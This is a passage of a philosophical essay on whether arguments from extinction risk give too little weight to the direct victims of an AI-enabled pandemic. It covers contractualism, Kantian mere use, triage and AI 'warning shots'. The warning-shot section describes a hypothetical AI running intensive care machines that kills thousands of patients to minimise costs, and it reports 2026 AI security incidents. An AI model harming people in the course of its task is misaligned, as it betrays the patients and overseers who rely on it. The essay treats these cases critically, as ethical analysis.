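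Finneron-Burns (2015), in *What We Owe to Future People*, applied one such theory to human extinction. The theory is T. M. Scanlon's *contractualism*, which holds that an act is wrong if any set of principles that nobody could reasonably reject would forbid it. She considered four reasons why extinction might be wrong:

1. Billions of happy people would never be born.
2. Intelligent life and civilization would end.
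3. People living at the time could suffer pain or die early.
4. They could also suffer psychologically, because their projects would lose their point or because they could not have children.

Finneron-Burns accepted only the third and fourth reasons. She argued that people who never exist cannot object to anything, and that nobody has to justify an act to them. The loss of civilization doesn't count either, unless it affects someone, because in Scanlon's theory only individuals' own reasons can defeat a principle. She kept these two reasons in her article *What's wrong with human extinction?* (2017).

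The third reason applies in full to a pandemic that kills 10 million people, because each victim dies early and many die painfully. The fourth applies in part. Survivors would grieve, and some would lose the people for whose sake they worked, but they could still expect others to carry on what they had begun. On this view, extinction is wrong for much the same reasons as a mass-casualty event, but it has many more victims and causes a despair that smaller disasters do not.

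A contractualist also does not add up the value of lives as Bostrom does, so no number of possible future people can swamp the claim of someone who will die in the pandemic. But a contractualist then needs another way to explain why preventing 10 million deaths matters more than preventing ten, which a cost-benefit analyst can explain easily.

Roberts (2025), in *Can We Explain the Extinction Intuition?*, defends a related view without relying on contractualism. She accepts that people who might never exist matter morally, but denies that every loss does. A loss counts against an outcome only if the person who suffers it exists in that outcome. A miserable child's suffering therefore counts against a world that contains the child. A happy child who is never born also misses something, but that loss does not count because the child does not exist in the world where it occurs. As she puts it,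 we don't have to have children, but if we do, we should make things better for them rather than worse.

She restricts Narveson's neutrality, holding that creating extra happy people makes an outcome neither better nor worse only if no other available outcome would have been better for those same people. She thinks that without some such limit, an argument by the philosopher John Broome defeats the slogan.

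On Roberts's view, the losses of the hypothetical pandemic's victims count in full, but those of people who would never be born because of extinction do not. The escalation argument still has some force, because extinction would also kill everyone alive, and the added risk of extinction contributes nearly as many expected deaths as the pandemic itself. Anyone who adds up deaths would then have two reasons of similar strength to prevent the pandemic, both based on people being killed.

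### Future people

Critics can object that these arguments give future people too little weight. This is a fair objection to ordinary cost-benefit analysis. At a discount rate of 7% a year, a death a century from now counts for only about 1/870 of a death today, and later deaths count for even less. Shulman and Thornley use that rate because it makes their conclusion harder to reach, without claiming that future people are unimportant. They argue that the programme is worth its cost even if future people count for nothing.

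Finneron-Burns thinks we owe future people the same justification as people alive now, provided that they will exist. But who gets born depends on when their parents conceive, so a pandemic that disrupted millions of lives would eventually lead to almost entirely different people being born. If it left behind an oppressive government, people born under that government whose lives were worth living could not complain that the pandemic had harmed them, because without it they would never have existed. Philosophers call this the *non-identity problem*.

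Finneron-Burns replies that people choosing a principle cannot know which individuals it will bring into existence, so they cannot use those individuals' existence as an excuse. People who ended up with bad lives could reasonably reject the principle that led to those lives. This seems a good answer for a contractualist, and in any case the difficulty concerns only the later effects of a disaster. The 10 million people killed by the pandemic already existed or would have been born anyway.

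In *On the Wrongness of Human Extinction*, Beard and Kaczmarek (2019) dispute contractualism's exclusion of people who might never exist, arguing that nothing in the theory rules out claims on their behalf. If they are right, contractualists would have to consider such people, though it would not follow that each one's claim equals that of someone about to die.

### Precautions for the worst cases

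A government that pays only for what protects living citizens may neglect measures that matter only if nearly everyone dies. Refuges are the clearest example, since a well-stocked bunker would save few people now alive, but its occupants could rebuild civilization. Shulman and Thornley also expect such a government to spend relatively more than a longtermist would on preventing nuclear war, which could kill billions of people without ending humanity's future, and relatively less on reducing the risks from AI and pandemics.

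Shulman and Thornley answer by counting citizens' moral concerns in the calculation. People pay to protect wilderness they will never visit, and they might pay something to protect humanity's future. If Americans were willing to contribute $5 each per year, the government could justify spending $1.65 billion a year on refuges, which Shulman and Thornley think would be enough to build extensive ones. This works only if people care enough to contribute, and Shulman and Thornley want longtermists to persuade them. Otherwise the refuges go unbuilt, which a longtermist will regard as a serious gap. The claim that extra spending would bring steeply diminishing returns is plausible for overlapping precautions such as safer laboratories and monitoring, but a bunker does a different job.

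### Why extinction seems worse than the deaths

Many people share Parfit's judgement that a war that kills everyone is far worse than one that kills 99%. If only deaths count, the first war is about 1% worse. The philosopher Jeff McMahan considers extinction the worst of all practically possible outcomes. He relies on a case devised by Jonathan Glover, in which a pill makes everyone alive as happy as possible but also infertile. McMahan argues that if taking the pill makes things worse, the reason must be that people who would have had good lives will never exist. Roberts replies that this assumes that losing the chance to exist counts against an outcome, which is the point in dispute.

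Finneron-Burns can explain some of the difference by the despair of people who know they are the last. This explanation fails if the end is too sudden for anyone to despair. Her theory also implies that extinction would wrong no one if everyone freely chose it and nobody suffered, which many will find hard to accept.

Kaczmarek and Beard, in *Human Extinction and Our Obligations to the Past*, say that human extinction would wrong our forebears by making their sacrifices for posterity less worthwhile. Their proposal explains why extinction could be worse than the deaths without counting unborn people. Finneron-Burns (2022), in *Human Extinction and Moral Worthwhileness*, objected that their central argument assumes, without support, that existing is an important benefit. Utilitarians also face a difficulty. The philosopher Owen Clifton notes, in a paper abstract posted by Queen's University,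 that a dystopia might contain more total happiness than a utopia, so total happiness does not explain why losing a utopian future would be terrible and losing a dystopian one would not.

People who think the deaths are reason enough can also believe that extinction would be especially bad. Finneron-Burns allows that it might be bad in some impersonal way even where it wrongs nobody, because contractualism covers only what people owe to one another. Accepting this gives them a further reason to fear extinction without reducing what they owe the 10 million.

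## Whether the argument treats victims as a mere means

Suppose someone prevents the invented pandemic, caring only about its effect on the chance of extinction. All 10 million people survive, but a critic might think she has still failed them. The usual name for this failure, treating people as a mere means, comes from Immanuel Kant, who wrote in 1785 that we must treat humanity "always at the same time as an end, never merely as a means".

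People can use each other as means without treating each other merely as means. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Treating Persons as Means* explains that waiters use customers to earn tips and customers use waiters to get a meal, and usually nobody does anything wrong. Kant's example of mere use was a borrower who promises to repay a loan without intending to. He thought treating a person merely as a means is always wrong, whatever good comes of it. Kantians therefore condemn a surgeon who kills an unwilling patient for his organs, even if the organs would save five others.

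### Whether a rescuer uses the people she saves

Treating a person *merely* as a means requires using him, and it is not obvious that a rescuer uses the people she rescues. The encyclopedia sets out the philosopher Samuel Kerstein's account, on which one person uses another if she intentionally does something to or with him to reach a goal and also intends his presence or participation to help her reach it. An usher who pushes a spectator aside to stop a child falling from a balcony does not use the spectator, who is only in the way. The account also implies that a doctor who treats a patient to save his life uses him, which some philosophers, including Parfit, find implausible.

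Most ways of preventing an AI-enabled pandemic don't meet the first condition. An engineer who trains a model to refuse dangerous requests acts on the model and, through it, on a would-be attacker, but she does nothing to the people who would otherwise have died and will never learn who they were.

Whether the second condition holds depends on how the pandemic would raise extinction risk. In Jim Terry's scenario, an attack frightens governments into building more dangerous weapons. Someone who wants to prevent that reaction doesn't need the potential victims to do anything. But Sienicki and Sienicki point out that the same people and institutions may both prevent disasters and help society recover from them. Someone who wants to keep doctors and engineers alive so that they can stop the next disaster is relying on their skills. A review of Kerstein's *How to Treat Persons* in Notre Dame Philosophical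 Reviews highlights his idea that we use people by using their capacities. By that standard, someone with this motive uses some of the people she saves.

She may still not use them *merely* as a means. In *What We Could Rationally Will*, Parfit (2002) compared two scientists who experiment on animals. One uses the most effective methods, whatever pain they cause. The other uses only painless methods, though she knows they are less effective. Both use the animals, but only the first treats them merely as a means. Parfit also described the bandits who held up his mother's boat on a Chinese river in the 1930s. Their principles allowed them to take only half of anyone's property, so they let her choose which of her two rings to keep. Parfit thought they did not treat her merely as a means, because a moral belief limited what they would do to her.

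On this view, whether someone treats others merely as a means depends partly on what she would have done if the facts had been different. If the first scientist happened to run a painless experiment, she would still be treating her animals merely as a means, because she would have hurt them if it had been convenient.

Helping people therefore does not rule out treating them merely as a means. In *Are Indirect Benefits Relevant to Health Care Allocation Decisions?* (du Toit and Millum, 2016), the owner of a sweatshop discovers that his workers make more clothes if they get a break, and gives them one for that reason alone. The workers are better off, but he is still treating them only as a means. This is the most useful example for critics of the escalation argument, because a person who would lose all interest in the pandemic if it had no effect on extinction has an attitude much like the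 owner's. The cases differ in that the owner profits from the workers' labour, while she asks nothing of the people she saves.

Even if her attitude is wrong, she may not be acting wrongly. Parfit imagined a gangster who regards other people as tools and buys a cup of coffee. He would rob the coffee seller if it were worth the trouble, but he pays, and in paying he does nothing wrong. In *Responses*, Parfit (2017) said the same of an egoist who saves a drowning child in the hope of a reward. The egoist deserves no moral credit for the rescue, but he does not act wrongly.

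Some philosophers think that a bad attitude can make a harmless act wrong. The encyclopedia's example is a salesman who threatens to expose a colleague's private life unless she gives him some information. She thinks he is joking and would have told him anyway. Even if he wrongs her, he does so by threatening her, and preventing a pandemic involves nothing like a threat.

So the ban on mere use gives the critics little help. The other half of Kant's formula, which tells us to treat people as ends, suits their complaint better. Kant thought that a person could wrong someone by showing him contempt, even without using him. Critics of the escalation argument can likewise grant that nobody uses the victims and still object that the argument gives them too little weight.

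### Usefulness in triage

Doctors and philosophers have argued for decades about whether a patient's usefulness to others should affect who gets treated. In 1962, when about 10,000 Americans were dying of kidney failure each year, a Seattle hospital had room for 17 patients on its new dialysis programme. Du Toit and Millum describe how a committee, which came to be called the "God Committee", chose among the medically suitable candidates. It ruled out anyone over 45 or unable to pay, then considered income, education, dependants and ability to help others. The organization that distributes organs for transplant in the United States now ignores patients' usefulness to others and considers medical need, likely benefit, waiting time and distance from the organ.

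The bioethicist Dan Brock examined this question in *Separate spheres and indirect benefits* (2003). He imagined a medicine that could save either two patients or one surgeon, who would then save five other people. Those five lives are an *indirect* benefit of treating her. He also imagined two groups with the same illness, one still working and the other retired, where treating the workers would also help their employers. Brock discussed two objections to choosing the workers for that reason.

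The first concerns fairness. The philosopher John Broome distinguishes a person's *claim* to something, which is a duty owed to that person, from other reasons for giving it to her. If equal medical need creates equal claims, the retired patients have as strong a claim as the workers. The employers' gain is a reason to treat the workers, but it doesn't strengthen the workers' claim. Brock thought that a large enough benefit to others could justify passing over the retired patients, but that doing so would still be unfair to them.

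The philosopher Frances Kamm raises the second objection. The workers have no complaint, since they need and want the treatment. In Kamm's view, the doctors treat the retired patients merely as means by turning them away for *not* being a means to the extra benefit.

Richard Chappell thought this objection was confused. In his blog post *Direct vs Indirect Beneficiaries* (2012), he replied that someone who gives medicine to a doctor rather than a janitor need not think the doctor matters more. The two have equal value as ends, but saving the doctor also helps other people, who are ends too. A comment under Toby Ord's name added that almost nobody would object to putting the medicine into a machine that saved several lives rather than giving it to a single patient, and that it would be odd to change one's mind on learning that a doctor did the machine's job.

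Du Toit and Millum argue that the Kantian requirement to treat people as ends can also count against ignoring indirect benefits. Suppose two patients need the only dose of a drug, and one of them has a sick child who will die without her care. If the doctors ignore the child because the drug would benefit the child only indirectly, they fail to treat the child as an end. The other patient may still think it unfair if they automatically choose the mother. But he would have the same complaint if the mother and child each needed half the dose, so the indirectness of the benefit doesn't explain why the choice seems unfair.

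These replies seem right about Kamm's version of the objection. They don't answer the fairness objection, which rests on what doctors owe each patient rather than on whether doctors use anyone.

The question became urgent in 2020, when hospitals feared running out of ventilators. In *Fair Allocation of Scarce Medical Resources in the Time of Covid-19*, Emanuel, Persad and colleagues recommended that tests, protective equipment, intensive care beds, ventilators and vaccines go first to front-line health workers and others who keep essential services running. They gave these workers priority "not because they are somehow more worthy" but because of their instrumental value, since more patients die, not only those with Covid-19, when doctors and nurses fall ill.

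This reasoning is stronger for vaccines than for ventilators. A vaccinated nurse can keep working, but a nurse who needs a ventilator may not recover in time to help anyone. According to The Hastings Center's *Why Health Care Workers Should Receive Priority Care for Covid-19*, this was one reason health workers did not get priority in earlier pandemics. Emanuel and colleagues acknowledged this uncertainty and added that priority would recognize the risks workers had taken and might discourage absenteeism. Chen, Shepherd and colleagues (2021), in *Who will receive the last ventilator*, answered that neither future usefulness nor past sacrifice could override the commitment to value each person's life equally.

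Much of this debate does not apply to the escalation argument. Kamm and Brock were concerned about the person a hospital must turn away when it has only one ventilator. Preventing a pandemic protects every potential victim, including those whose survival makes no difference to the risk of extinction. Brock also thought the objections weaker when legislators divide public money between health and other purposes, because they are not choosing between the medical needs of particular people.

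The objections also apply when a government has to ration prevention. Suppose it can protect only one of two regions from a pathogen and chooses the one with more scientists, because losing them would do more damage to humanity's future. Like the retired patients, the people in the other region face the same danger as those chosen, but the government passes them over because they are less useful. Anyone who thinks the Seattle committee acted unfairly has reason to think the same of this government, even if a large enough difference in extinction risk would justify its choice.

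### One thought too many

A nurse might be glad to get the ventilator and still dislike hearing that she got it because the hospital was short of staff. In the 1970s the philosopher Bernard Williams gave an example of a right act based on the wrong kind of thought. A man can save only one of two people, and one of them is his wife. He might reason that she is his wife and that in such situations it is permissible to save one's wife. Williams thought this gave him "one thought too many", since his wife might have hoped he would save her simply because she is his wife.

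Someone who hears that 10 million people may die, and has to work out the effect on extinction risk before deciding whether it matters, seems to have a similar fault. Her case is worse in one way, because Williams's man does think about his wife, whereas a person who cares only about extinction leaves out the thought of the victims, which should have come first.

But the escalation argument doesn't have to replace that thought. In 2007 Margaret Chan, then head of the WHO, said that there were "already compelling reasons" to fight tuberculosis, which causes enormous suffering, and offered the economic benefits as "a further incentive". Few people would conclude that she cared only about the economy. Similarly, a writer who discusses the deaths first and then adds extinction risk gives readers no reason to doubt her concern for the victims.

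Williams's example is also about a marriage, in which each partner expects special concern from the other. Nobody can have that concern for 10 million strangers, and people don't expect it of a finance ministry. Brock makes a related point about medical roles. Seriously ill patients need to trust that their doctor is committed to them above other concerns, but legislators are responsible for all the effects of their decisions. Mentioning extinction in a budget request is therefore part of an official's job, though it would be strange for a doctor to mention it at a patient's bedside.

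People also choose arguments to suit their readers. Beckstead wrote for people who already put the long-term future first, so the reason he gave them may not have been his only one. Parfit's test is a better guide to someone's concern. A person passes if she would still want to prevent the pandemic after learning that it had no effect on extinction risk. Bostrom passes a version of this test, since he thought more spending on epidemics was probably worth the cost even leaving existential risk aside.

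A person with limited time might move to another problem on learning this and still care about the victims, just as a doctor who leaves a quiet ward for a crowded one still cares about the patients she left. The test should therefore be whether the person still regards the 10 million deaths as a reason to act, even if she finds a stronger reason elsewhere.

### Counted but outweighed

A utilitarian counts every death as a loss whatever happens afterwards, so she does not give the victims only instrumental value, though critics sometimes suggest this of writers who put extinction first. If the pandemic had no effect on extinction, she would still have a strong reason to prevent its 10 million deaths. The sweatshop owner, by contrast, has no reason to give his workers a break once it stops raising output.

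*Tendentious Terminology in Ethics* (Philosophy News), which defends consequentialism, argues that the phrase "mere means" counts against the theory only if critics redefine it. That is fair if "mere" has its ordinary meaning. But the victims can have final value in the calculation and still make almost no difference to the result, depending on who else counts.

If we count only the 8.2 billion people now alive, the invented pandemic's added extinction risk amounts to 8.2 million expected deaths, so the 10 million direct deaths make up about 55% of the total expected loss. A pandemic with half as many direct deaths and the same effect on extinction risk would be about 27% less bad, which could easily change a government's priorities.

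In this version of the argument, the potential victims of the pandemic and of extinction are also the same people. Someone alive today who does not know whether she would be among the 10 million has about a 0.12% chance of dying in the pandemic and about a 0.1% chance of dying from the added extinction risk. Both reasons for prevention concern her own life, so it is hard to see how acting on them treats her as a mere means.

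On Bostrom's figure of 10^16 future lives, the expected loss from the added extinction risk is a million times the pandemic's direct toll. Those 10 million deaths matter only as much as a change in the estimated risk from 0.1 to 0.1000001 percentage points. Nobody can estimate the risk to one significant figure, let alone seven, so any revision of the estimate would matter far more than the deaths. The argument therefore counts the victims, but their deaths never affect its conclusion.

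Future losses swamp the direct toll when we combine a theory that adds up lives with the assumption that the future will contain an enormous number of them. With Thorstad's constant extinction risk of 20% per century, a utilitarian would still count the direct toll as a fifth of the total loss.

A defender can say that a person's interests can be outweighed without being disregarded. In one of Parfit's cases, a lifeboat can reach either one person on a rock or five people on another before the tide covers both. Almost everyone thinks it is at least permissible to save the five, and few would say that this treats the one as a mere means. The same choice at a ratio of a million to one might seem to differ only in size.

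The lifeboat case differs from the pandemic case in two ways. The five people on the rock exist and will certainly die without the boat, whereas the 10 trillion lives weighed against the pandemic's direct toll come from multiplying a small probability by a vast number of people, most of whom do not exist yet. The person on the other rock would also have decided the matter if only one other person had been in danger, but the pandemic's direct toll would almost never decide anything, because almost every large policy has some effect on extinction risk that could outweigh it. Kamm (2023), in *Allocation of scarce resources, disability, and parity*, describes people who are moral equals as "not substitutable". Someone who agrees might accept the choice in the lifeboat case and still object to a method that lets gains to some people cancel losses to others without limit.

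Brock noticed a milder version of the problem in medicine. The economic benefits of treating drug addiction can far exceed the benefits to the patients. He worried that once planners count indirect benefits, there is "no obvious stopping point" in time, and their estimates become less reliable the further ahead they look. He considered giving indirect benefits less weight as a compromise, but saw no principled way to choose the weight.

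That compromise could work for addiction, but it does little against numbers like Bostrom's. If a government gave the added extinction risk one-thousandth of its normal weight, the risk would still outweigh the direct toll a thousand times over. The two would be equal only at one-millionth, and it is hard to think of a reason to choose that weight except that it makes them equal. For the direct toll to influence its decisions, a government would have to count it separately, for example by reserving part of its budget for protecting people now alive.

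### Three readings of the charge

The charge that the escalation argument treats victims as a mere means could be that the argument implies their deaths have no final value, that it implies their deaths have no practical weight, or that the person making it has the wrong motive. The table shows how well each version of the charge holds against the main positions.

| Position | No final value | No practical weight | Wrong motive |
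|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction first, deciding by a sum that includes 10^16 lives | False | True | Depends on the person |
| Risk factors, ranking disasters only by existential risk | False of Ord and Beckstead | True of the ranking | Depends on the person |
| Risk factors, with the direct toll as a separate reason | False | False, if the direct toll stays out of the sum | Unlikely |
| The deaths are reason enough | False | False | Possible |

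The first reading is wrong about every writer discussed here. Ord's measure includes only changes in existential risk, but he can use it without believing that nothing else has value. Beckstead set expected deaths aside to see what followed from the long-term aim alone. The reading would be true of someone who cared about humanity's survival and not at all about the people who make it up, but neither man holds that view.

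The second reading is the most damaging, and it doesn't depend on anyone's feelings. A compassionate person who decides by Bostrom's sum will give the 10 million deaths as little influence as a cold person would. She can escape the charge by adopting a smaller estimate of the future or by refusing to decide everything with one sum. Bostrom does the latter when he says maxipok is not an absolute principle, but he doesn't say how much weight the other moral ends should get.

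The third reading applies to people more than to positions, and it can apply even to people who use the simplest argument. Shulman and Thornley advise longtermists to campaign for catastrophe prevention by arguing that it protects living citizens. A longtermist who follows this advice gives voters the reason that concerns the victims, though she may have joined the campaign for a different reason. On Parfit's view she does nothing wrong in supporting the programme, and the people it protects are just as safe whatever her motive. Whether she has the wrong attitude depends on whether she would still want to protect them if their deaths posed no threat to humanity's future.

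## Where the two reasons give different advice

The dispute is about more than motives, because concern for the victims and concern about extinction can lead people to act differently. Both are reasons to prevent the invented pandemic, which kills 10 million people and also makes extinction more likely. But they can support different choices about a pandemic that kills just as many people and leaves humanity safer afterwards. The same is true of decisions about whom to protect, which of two disasters to prevent, and how to spend money after a disaster.

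### When a disaster makes humanity safer

Suppose the pandemic still kills 10 million people, but it frightens governments into imposing strict controls on dangerous AI and biological research, and the chance of extinction ends up lower than it would have been without the pandemic. People who care about the victims have the same reason to prevent the pandemic as before, but people who care only about extinction now have a reason to let it happen.

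Someone who counts both has to compare their sizes. With 10^16 future lives at stake, a fall of one in a billion in the chance of extinction cancels the direct toll:

10^16 × 10^−9 = 10^7, or 10 million lives

Any larger fall makes the pandemic a good thing by this calculation. If the chance of extinction fell by 0.1 percentage points, the expected gain would be 10 trillion lives, and the calculation would imply that someone who could stop the pandemic for free should let it run. The escalation argument gets its strength from the same multiplication, which favors a pandemic that lowers extinction risk as strongly as it counts against one that raises it.

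The fewer future lives we expect, the harder the reversal becomes. With Thorstad's constant extinction risk of 20% per century, the chance of extinction would have to fall by 0.025 percentage points to offset the deaths. If only the eight billion people now alive count, it would have to fall by 0.125 points, or 1 in 800. Above that, even someone who simply added up the lives of people now alive would favour letting the pandemic happen. For people who add up lives, the two reasons therefore conflict when the reduction is between one in a billion and 1 in 800.

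Bostrom ended his 2013 paper by noting that a major catastrophe might one day draw attention to existential risk. He called this "the worst possible way for our minds to be concentrated", though he thought the chance of it over several decades was not negligible. The remark shows that he does not want such a disaster, but his calculation does not support the remark. If a catastrophe drew enough attention to cut existential risk by one in a million, by his figure the gain would be 10 billion lives, more than the number of people now alive. He has to rely on the other moral ends he mentions elsewhere to justify the remark.

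#### Whether disasters teach the right lesson

Someone who puts preventing extinction first can avoid the conclusion by arguing that disasters don't, on balance, make humanity safer. Beckstead's 2015 essay for GiveWell argued this about disasters that kill hundreds of millions. He thought people learn narrow lessons from them. Advocates of biosecurity often cite the 1918 influenza, for example, but it did little to prepare anyone for nuclear weapons. A disaster that killed hundreds of millions would also carry all the long-term dangers he had described, which he considered an extremely large harm to accept for better preparation against disasters of the same type.

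Others had suggested to Beckstead that a catastrophe might slow technology down and give humanity time to mature before it built advanced AI. He replied that it is hard to prepare for a technology decades ahead, because nobody knows what work it will require. The quality of the people and institutions in charge matters whatever the technology turns out to be, and a catastrophe could damage both.

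Soeren Mindermann, commenting on the essay, pointed out that the 1918 influenza was not caused by a failure of global coordination, whereas many other disasters would be. A disaster of that kind might teach governments to cooperate. Beckstead answered that coordination failures had helped cause many devastating wars, which had not noticeably prepared anyone to cooperate on climate change. Mindermann also argued that extra time could itself improve institutions, and that people who expect society to be unready for AI might even see a catastrophe as "the only path to a positive outcome". Beckstead accepted that time could help, but he doubted that a catastrophe would slow technology more than it slowed social progress. He expected civilization to be reasonably well prepared on its present course, so he saw more room for the risk to rise than to fall, and was uneasy about "rocking the boat".

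That last reason depends on his optimism about the present course, which he called highly uncertain. Someone who thinks extinction is likely unless something changes has less to lose from disrupting that course. So people who already think the world is very dangerous are the most easily persuaded by the escalation argument, but also the most likely to find a warning shot attractive.

#### AI warning shots

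Yet some of the most pessimistic writers on AI argue strongly against hoping for a warning shot. In *The myth of AI warning shots as cavalry*, Elmore (2025), who founded the campaign group PauseAI US, imagines an AI system that runs intensive care machines and kills several thousand patients to minimize costs and suffering. One hospital blames a power cut and another a faulty update. By the time investigators find the cause, much of the public has lost interest, and some people are arguing about whether doctors should have kept the patients alive at all. She thinks a disaster works as a warning only if people already understand the danger it illustrates.

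Elmore also has a moral objection. She says she will never hope for a disaster, because she is trying to prevent disasters. This objection would hold even if her prediction that the public would be confused turned out to be wrong in a particular case.

*Warning shots for AI existential risk* (2026), a LessWrong post by people who want an immediate halt to the most advanced AI development, lists eight conditions for a useful warning. The event must happen, and early enough to allow a response. It must be shocking, sudden and surprising. People must blame AI for it and turn against further AI development, and someone must have a workable policy ready. An older LessWrong post, *What convincing warning shot could help prevent extinction*, adds that humanity might pass the point of no return without noticing, so that even a convincing warning would come too late.

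A pandemic would be shocking and sudden, but hard to blame on AI. Scientists still disagree about where Covid-19 came from, and showing that the maker of a pathogen had used AI would be harder still. Governments might also respond by using more AI to develop vaccines and detect outbreaks. Worse, a severe pandemic could keep them too busy to regulate AI while companies went on developing it. The post estimates that Covid-19 killed 15 to 35 million people, and finds that governments have done surprisingly little since to protect people from the next pandemic. A pandemic, the most common example of an AI mass-casualty event, would therefore be a poor warning about AI.

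Politicians and companies may also draw whatever lesson suits them from a disaster. *Will there be warning shots?* (2025), a page on the If Anyone Builds It website, which accompanies a book arguing that superintelligent AI would kill everyone, describes a scenario in which a terrorist uses AI to make a biological weapon. Companies might then claim that they must hurry to build AI that can defend against pandemics. As a historical example, the page describes how the US government responded to the attacks of 11 September 2001 by overthrowing the government of Iraq, which was largely unconnected to them, because some officials already wanted to. According to the page, politicians could similarly use a minor AI disaster to ban superintelligence, but only if people in government had prepared for it.

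*Preparing for a warning shot*, a forum post, makes the most favourable case for warning shots. Governments usually respond to failures that have already happened, so a pause or compulsory oversight may become politically possible only after an incident. The response could be good or bad, so people who prepare for it might have a lot of influence. The post does not recommend wanting an incident, and warns that encouraging one has its own dangers. That seems right, since planning to make good use of a disaster doesn't commit anyone to letting it happen.

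Events in 2026 also suggest that a warning need not kill anyone. Demis Hassabis, the chair of Google DeepMind, called recent security incidents involving AI models "early warning shots" but said they were not major because the systems were not yet very powerful (The Straits Times' *AI worms, 'major' incident fears spur safety calls at industry summit*, October 2026). OpenAI stopped training its latest models for two weeks in August and then resumed under tighter controls, according to Gulf News' *AI researchers warn superintelligence could threaten humanity*. An OpenAI policy official told a forum in New Delhi that the company had slowed down after the incidents (News India Times' *Tycoons Amplify Calls For Stronger AI Rules As Risks Mount*, 2026).

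Two weeks is a modest response, and it came from one company. Common Dreams' *'Don't Wait, Regulate'* includes the gloomier prediction that, going by history, nobody will act "until the AI starts killing people". But for someone whose only aim is to prevent extinction, a near miss is better than a disaster, because it can prompt precautions without weakening the institutions that must carry them out. She would have reason to let a disaster happen only if nothing milder would prompt those precautions, and nobody could be confident of that beforehand.

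These arguments make it unlikely that anyone would be right to count on a warning shot. But a disaster might still, on balance, lower the chance of extinction by one in a billion, and no historical evidence is precise enough to rule that out.

### Whose deaths count for more

Beckstead (2013) made the remark that Torres objects to, about saving lives in rich and poor countries, in the opening chapter of his doctoral thesis. He was defending the claim that, from a global perspective, what matters most is how our actions affect the course of civilization over millions, billions and trillions of years.

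He applied this to everyday good deeds. Curing a child's blindness benefits the child, the parents, the school and later everyone who gains from the child's work. If these *ripple effects* continue for long enough, they can outweigh the benefit to the child. He gave two examples of how this might change people's priorities. One was reducing suffering on factory farms, which he thought had very small ripple effects, so he now considered it much less important, compared with other things, than he used to.

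His other example was the remark about rich and poor countries. He wrote that, by ordinary humanitarian standards, saving lives in either is about equally important. He ranked saving lives in rich countries higher only because he thought it might have larger ripple effects.

Beckstead used "important" to refer only to good and bad consequences for the world as a whole, and left aside questions of justice, special obligations and how much the present generation should sacrifice. He did not claim great confidence in his main thesis, and he allowed that trying to "maximize predictable benefits to people alive today" might often be better advice than trying to benefit future generations directly.

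Torres has argued that this way of thinking reinforces racial subordination. Defenders reply that longtermism does not require anyone to give money to the rich, since a donation achieves much more in a poor country.

The reply works for most donations, but it is weaker in a pandemic. When vaccine is scarce, a dose costs about the same whoever receives it, so other things may be equal or even favour the poor country. Suppose a shipment would save 1.5 million people in a poor region, where the disease is spreading fast, or 500,000 in a rich one. Anyone who gives each victim equal weight would send it to the poor region. Someone who also counts 10^16 future lives would send it to the rich region if that reduced the chance of extinction by just over one in 10 billion more than sending it to the poor region would.

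The thesis gives less reason to expect such a difference than either side tends to assume. Innovation and productivity speed up development, which Beckstead distinguishes from changing the direction of civilization. He also leaves open how faster development affects existential risk. If most of the danger comes from new technology, saving more innovators could make extinction more likely, and the calculation would then favour the poor region. He admits that nobody knows how much ordinary actions affect the distant future, or how positive those effects are.

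Beckstead's argument doesn't show that people in rich countries should come first. A critic can still object to the method, because it lets a guess about people's usefulness outweigh the number saved. An official allocating vaccine has to consider justice, even though a thesis about consequences can reasonably leave it out.

### A contained disaster and a smaller one that could spread

Suppose a government can prevent only one of two AI disasters. In one, a fault in the software that runs chemical plants kills five million people and has no further consequences. In the other, an attack with an AI-designed pathogen kills 10,000 people, but rival governments respond by developing more dangerous pathogens, which raises the chance of extinction by 0.01 percentage points. The chemical accident is 500 times worse in direct deaths.

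The sum of direct and later expected deaths depends, again, on the future:

| Assumption about the future | Accident | Attack | Prevent first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only people alive today count | 5 million | 0.81 million | Accident |
| Future people count; risk stays at 20% per century | 5 million | 4.01 million | Accident, narrowly |
| Future people count; risk stays at 1% per century | 5 million | 80 million | Attack |
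| A billion people live for a billion years | 5 million | 1 trillion | Attack |

With Bostrom's figure, the government should still prevent the attack even if the accident would kill everyone in China and India. Under Bostrom's 2002 scheme, a worldwide accident of this kind would be a "global endurable risk", the category that *Endgame Philosophy* objects to.

Beckstead's case for a dual focus applies only to disasters that might do lasting damage to civilization. He wrote that if he had been confident that a disaster killing hundreds of millions would merely "set back the clock", he might have thought that only something like extinction could change civilization's long-term course. His argument gives no long-term reason to worry about a disaster without lasting effects, however large it is.

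Officials can rarely be sure that a real disaster will stay contained. An accident that killed five million people would probably bring down governments, and might frighten others into either cooperation or recklessness. An official therefore has good evidence about the number of deaths and hardly any about whether the disaster could lead to extinction. This makes it easy to decide which disaster to prioritise and then invent a way it could cause extinction. Anyone who insists on preventing the attack rather than the larger accident should at least explain why the attack would provoke an arms race and the accident would not.

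A milder version of the choice concerns timing. Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist who has long warned about AI, told AFP that fears about extinction do not concern current systems. He thought people misusing AI, for example in a terrorist attack, posed a higher risk for the next year or two (Gulf News). A government that wanted to protect its present citizens would start with misuse. One that wanted above all to prevent extinction might spend the same money on controlling the more capable systems that could follow. Much of the work overlaps, since stronger security helps against both dangers, but a fund that can pay for only one research team has to choose between them.

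### Relief or shelters

After a disaster, the two reasons can give different advice about whether to spend money on the survivors. Suppose the pandemic leaves millions of people hungry and without medical care. A billion dollars spent on relief would save 200,000 of them. The same money would build and stock shelters for 10,000 people, who could restart civilization if everyone else died in a later catastrophe.

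Concern for people now alive favours relief by a wide margin. If the shelters had a 1% chance of being needed and always worked, they would save 100 people in expectation. With 10^16 future lives at stake, however, the shelters are the better choice if they reduce the chance of extinction by more than 1 in 50 billion (200,000 ÷ 10^16). Beckstead thought there was limited scope for improving humanity's chances with more shelters, but a limited improvement could still be far larger than that.

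Relief can also reduce extinction risk by keeping governments stable and preventing wars. Someone who cares mainly about extinction might therefore fund it generously, though not for the same survivors as someone who cares only about hunger. If people were equally hungry in a nuclear-armed country with dangerous neighbours and on an isolated island, she would send the food to the nuclear-armed country, while the other donor would have no reason to prefer it. She would give low priority to care for survivors who are certain to die. Beckstead used hospice care as an example of a good whose lasting effects are arguably much smaller than those of improving people's computers.

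Spending on recovery, such as rebuilding hospitals and training new doctors, is often easier to agree on, because it saves survivors and leaves society better able to handle the next disaster. But people still disagree over the details. For example, if scientific skill passes from teachers to students, as Beckstead thought, reopening a research university might do more for the long-term future than reopening a village clinic.

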